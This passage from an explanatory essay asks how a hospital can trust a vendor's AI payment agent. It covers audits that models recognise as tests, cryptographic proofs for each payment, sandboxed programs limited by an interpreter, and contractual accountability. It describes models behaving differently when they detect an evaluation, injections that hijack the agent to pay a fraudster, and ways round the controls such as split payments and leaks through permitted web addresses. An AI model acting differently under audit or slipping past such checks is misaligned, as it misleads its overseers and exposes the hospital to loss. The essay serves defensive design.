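| Success at respecting warnings | 10.2 to 37.4 points lower than in real use | Higher for all six models |

The models behaved worse in the test, apparently because many of them misjudged its purpose. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting planted instructions. Hsu and Arnesen matched the test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models are too few to establish a general rule.

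Other research has found that recognising a test has little effect on how models behave. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than one percentage point in how often they complied with requests, and a 2026 study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Recognition alone is therefore weak evidence that an audit is wrong. Even so, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

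A model whose hash matches the one in Larch's audit report may still behave differently for the hospital than it did for the auditor, because the clues that distinguish a test from real work are in the input, which the hash doesn't cover. The hash may also fail to identify the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a hash of the weights would presumably be identical for both.

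Evaluation awareness can also be a common cause of different firms' errors. In the example of the three testing firms, each signs for 95% of fit agents and 10% of unfit ones. If one unfit agent in five could recognise any audit and behave perfectly during it, all three firms would sign for those agents, while still signing independently for 10% of the other unfit agents. One signature would then have a likelihood ratio of 3.4 instead of 9.5, and three together would have a ratio of 4.3 instead of 857. Three signatures would raise the hospital's confidence from 50% to 81%, instead of to 99.9%. If models instead behave worse in tests, as in OpenAI's study, fit agents will fail more often and a failure will be weaker evidence against an agent.

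The hospital can reduce the problem by mixing test invoices into ordinary work and having the bank hold those payments. The invoices and everything the agent looks up have to look real. OpenAI found that models can detect even simulations based on real conversations if the simulated tools give inconsistent replies.

### Proving that each payment follows a rule

Instead of predicting what the agent will do, the hospital could require proof that each payment follows a rule. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes this:

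1. The hospital writes its rule as a logical formula.
2. A compiler translates the formula into equations.
3. Larch's software attaches a short cryptographic proof to each payment instruction, showing that the payment satisfies the equations.
4. The bank checks the proof and refuses the payment if the check fails.

In Gabbay's translation, a true statement has the value 0 and a false one has a positive value. "A equals B" becomes (A − B)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. A limit has the value 0 if the payment is within it and 1 if not.

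The hospital's rule might be that the account number must match the contract, and that the payment must be no more than £10,000 or have a manager's approval. If approval counts as 0 when present and 1 when missing, the rule becomes

value = (limit × approval) + (account number − contract's account number)²

| Payment | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| £2,310, correct account, no approval | (0 × 1) + 0 = 0 | Accepted |
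| £84,000, correct account, no approval | (1 × 1) + 0 = 1 | Refused |
| £84,000, correct account, approved | (1 × 0) + 0 = 0 | Accepted |
| £2,310, account number wrong by 3, no approval | (0 × 1) + 3² = 9 | Refused |

The proof works even if an injection has taken over the agent, because a payment to the fraudster's account can't satisfy the equation. With a zero-knowledge proof, the bank could confirm that an account was in the contract without seeing the contract.

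For a rule this simple, though, the bank could do the arithmetic itself. A proof is more useful when the rule involves confidential data or a calculation too long to repeat. A proof also doesn't show that its inputs are true. If Larch supplies the contract's account number, it can supply a false one and prove that the payment matches. To prevent this, the hospital would have to sign the contract details, and the formula would have to check both that signature and the manager's.

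The proof also doesn't show that the rule is good. The rule has no monthly limit, so the agent could still get round it by splitting a payment. The hospital could add that limit, but it can't write a formula for "pay only genuine invoices". It can require a matching order and a delivery record, but a fraudster may fake both. Gabbay calls this the specification gap and says that mathematics and cryptography alone can't close it. He also notes that the compiler could contain errors. His paper is a proposal and gives no measurements of how long it would take to produce a proof for a real agent.

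### Limiting what the program can do

*Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026) describes a way to restrict a program before it runs. Developers compile the program into WebAssembly, a format in which it can use only the outside functions it lists. A certifier checks that none of those functions can send data, change files or contact other services, then signs the program's hash. Before running the program, the system checks the signature and inspects the list again.

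The certified program can only return a request, such as "pay £84,000 to this account". A separate program, the *interpreter*, checks the request against the hospital's limits and either carries it out or rejects it. Larch's program cannot contact the bank directly, whatever is in its code or its model's input.

The hospital could limit payments to £10,000 each and £50,000 per day. As long as the interpreter works and is the only route to the bank, a hijacked agent can't lose more than £50,000 in a day. This guarantee is more useful than a prediction that the agent will probably behave. The agent could still pay the fraudster £10,000 five times in a day. McCann also acknowledges that a certified program could leak confidential data by including it in a web address that the interpreter allows the program to visit.

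The guarantee depends on five components, including the interpreter, the checks before loading and the list of permitted functions. If Larch runs them, the hospital needs hardware attestation for them too. McCann works for the company that develops the system and tested it on four of its programs. Checking a program took about 50 microseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. He proved the main results by hand and did not check the proofs by computer.

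### Holding someone responsible

Defenders of identity and provenance schemes can reply that the main purpose is accountability, not prediction. If the agent pays a fraudster, the hospital can use a certificate to find out whom to blame. A build record helps Larch find which version was at fault and which other payments it made. Customers can then refuse to deal with Larch, which gives it a reason to be careful beforehand. Gabbay, citing a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, likewise says that accountability requires evidence of where, why, how and by whom agents are used.

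There is good evidence that knowing who was responsible makes it possible to exclude them. Browser makers could remove DigiNotar because they knew whose keys had signed the false certificates, and Nikon could revoke the certificates behind its misleading signatures. But browser makers acted only after someone had intercepted Gmail users' traffic.

The experiment in Gujarat is some of the best evidence that accountability changes conduct, though it concerns factories rather than AI agents. The regulator could always identify each factory, but this achieved little until auditors began reporting honestly and the dirtiest plants risked penalties.

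Honest reports and credible penalties can both be missing for agents. An operator excluded from the ERC-8004 registries can return under a new name, so exclusion is a weak penalty. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents by April 2026. The EU's AI Act classifies risks but doesn't specify who is responsible when an agent exceeds its authority.

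The hospital can fill part of this gap with a contract. Larch could agree to reimburse any payment that breaks the hospital's written rules, keep records that identify the version responsible, and carry insurance for amounts it couldn't afford. The certificate would then help the hospital recover the £84,000, even though it didn't help predict the loss. But the certificate wouldn't identify the fraudster who planted the instructions, so Larch would face the threat of blame while the attacker remained free to try another hospital.
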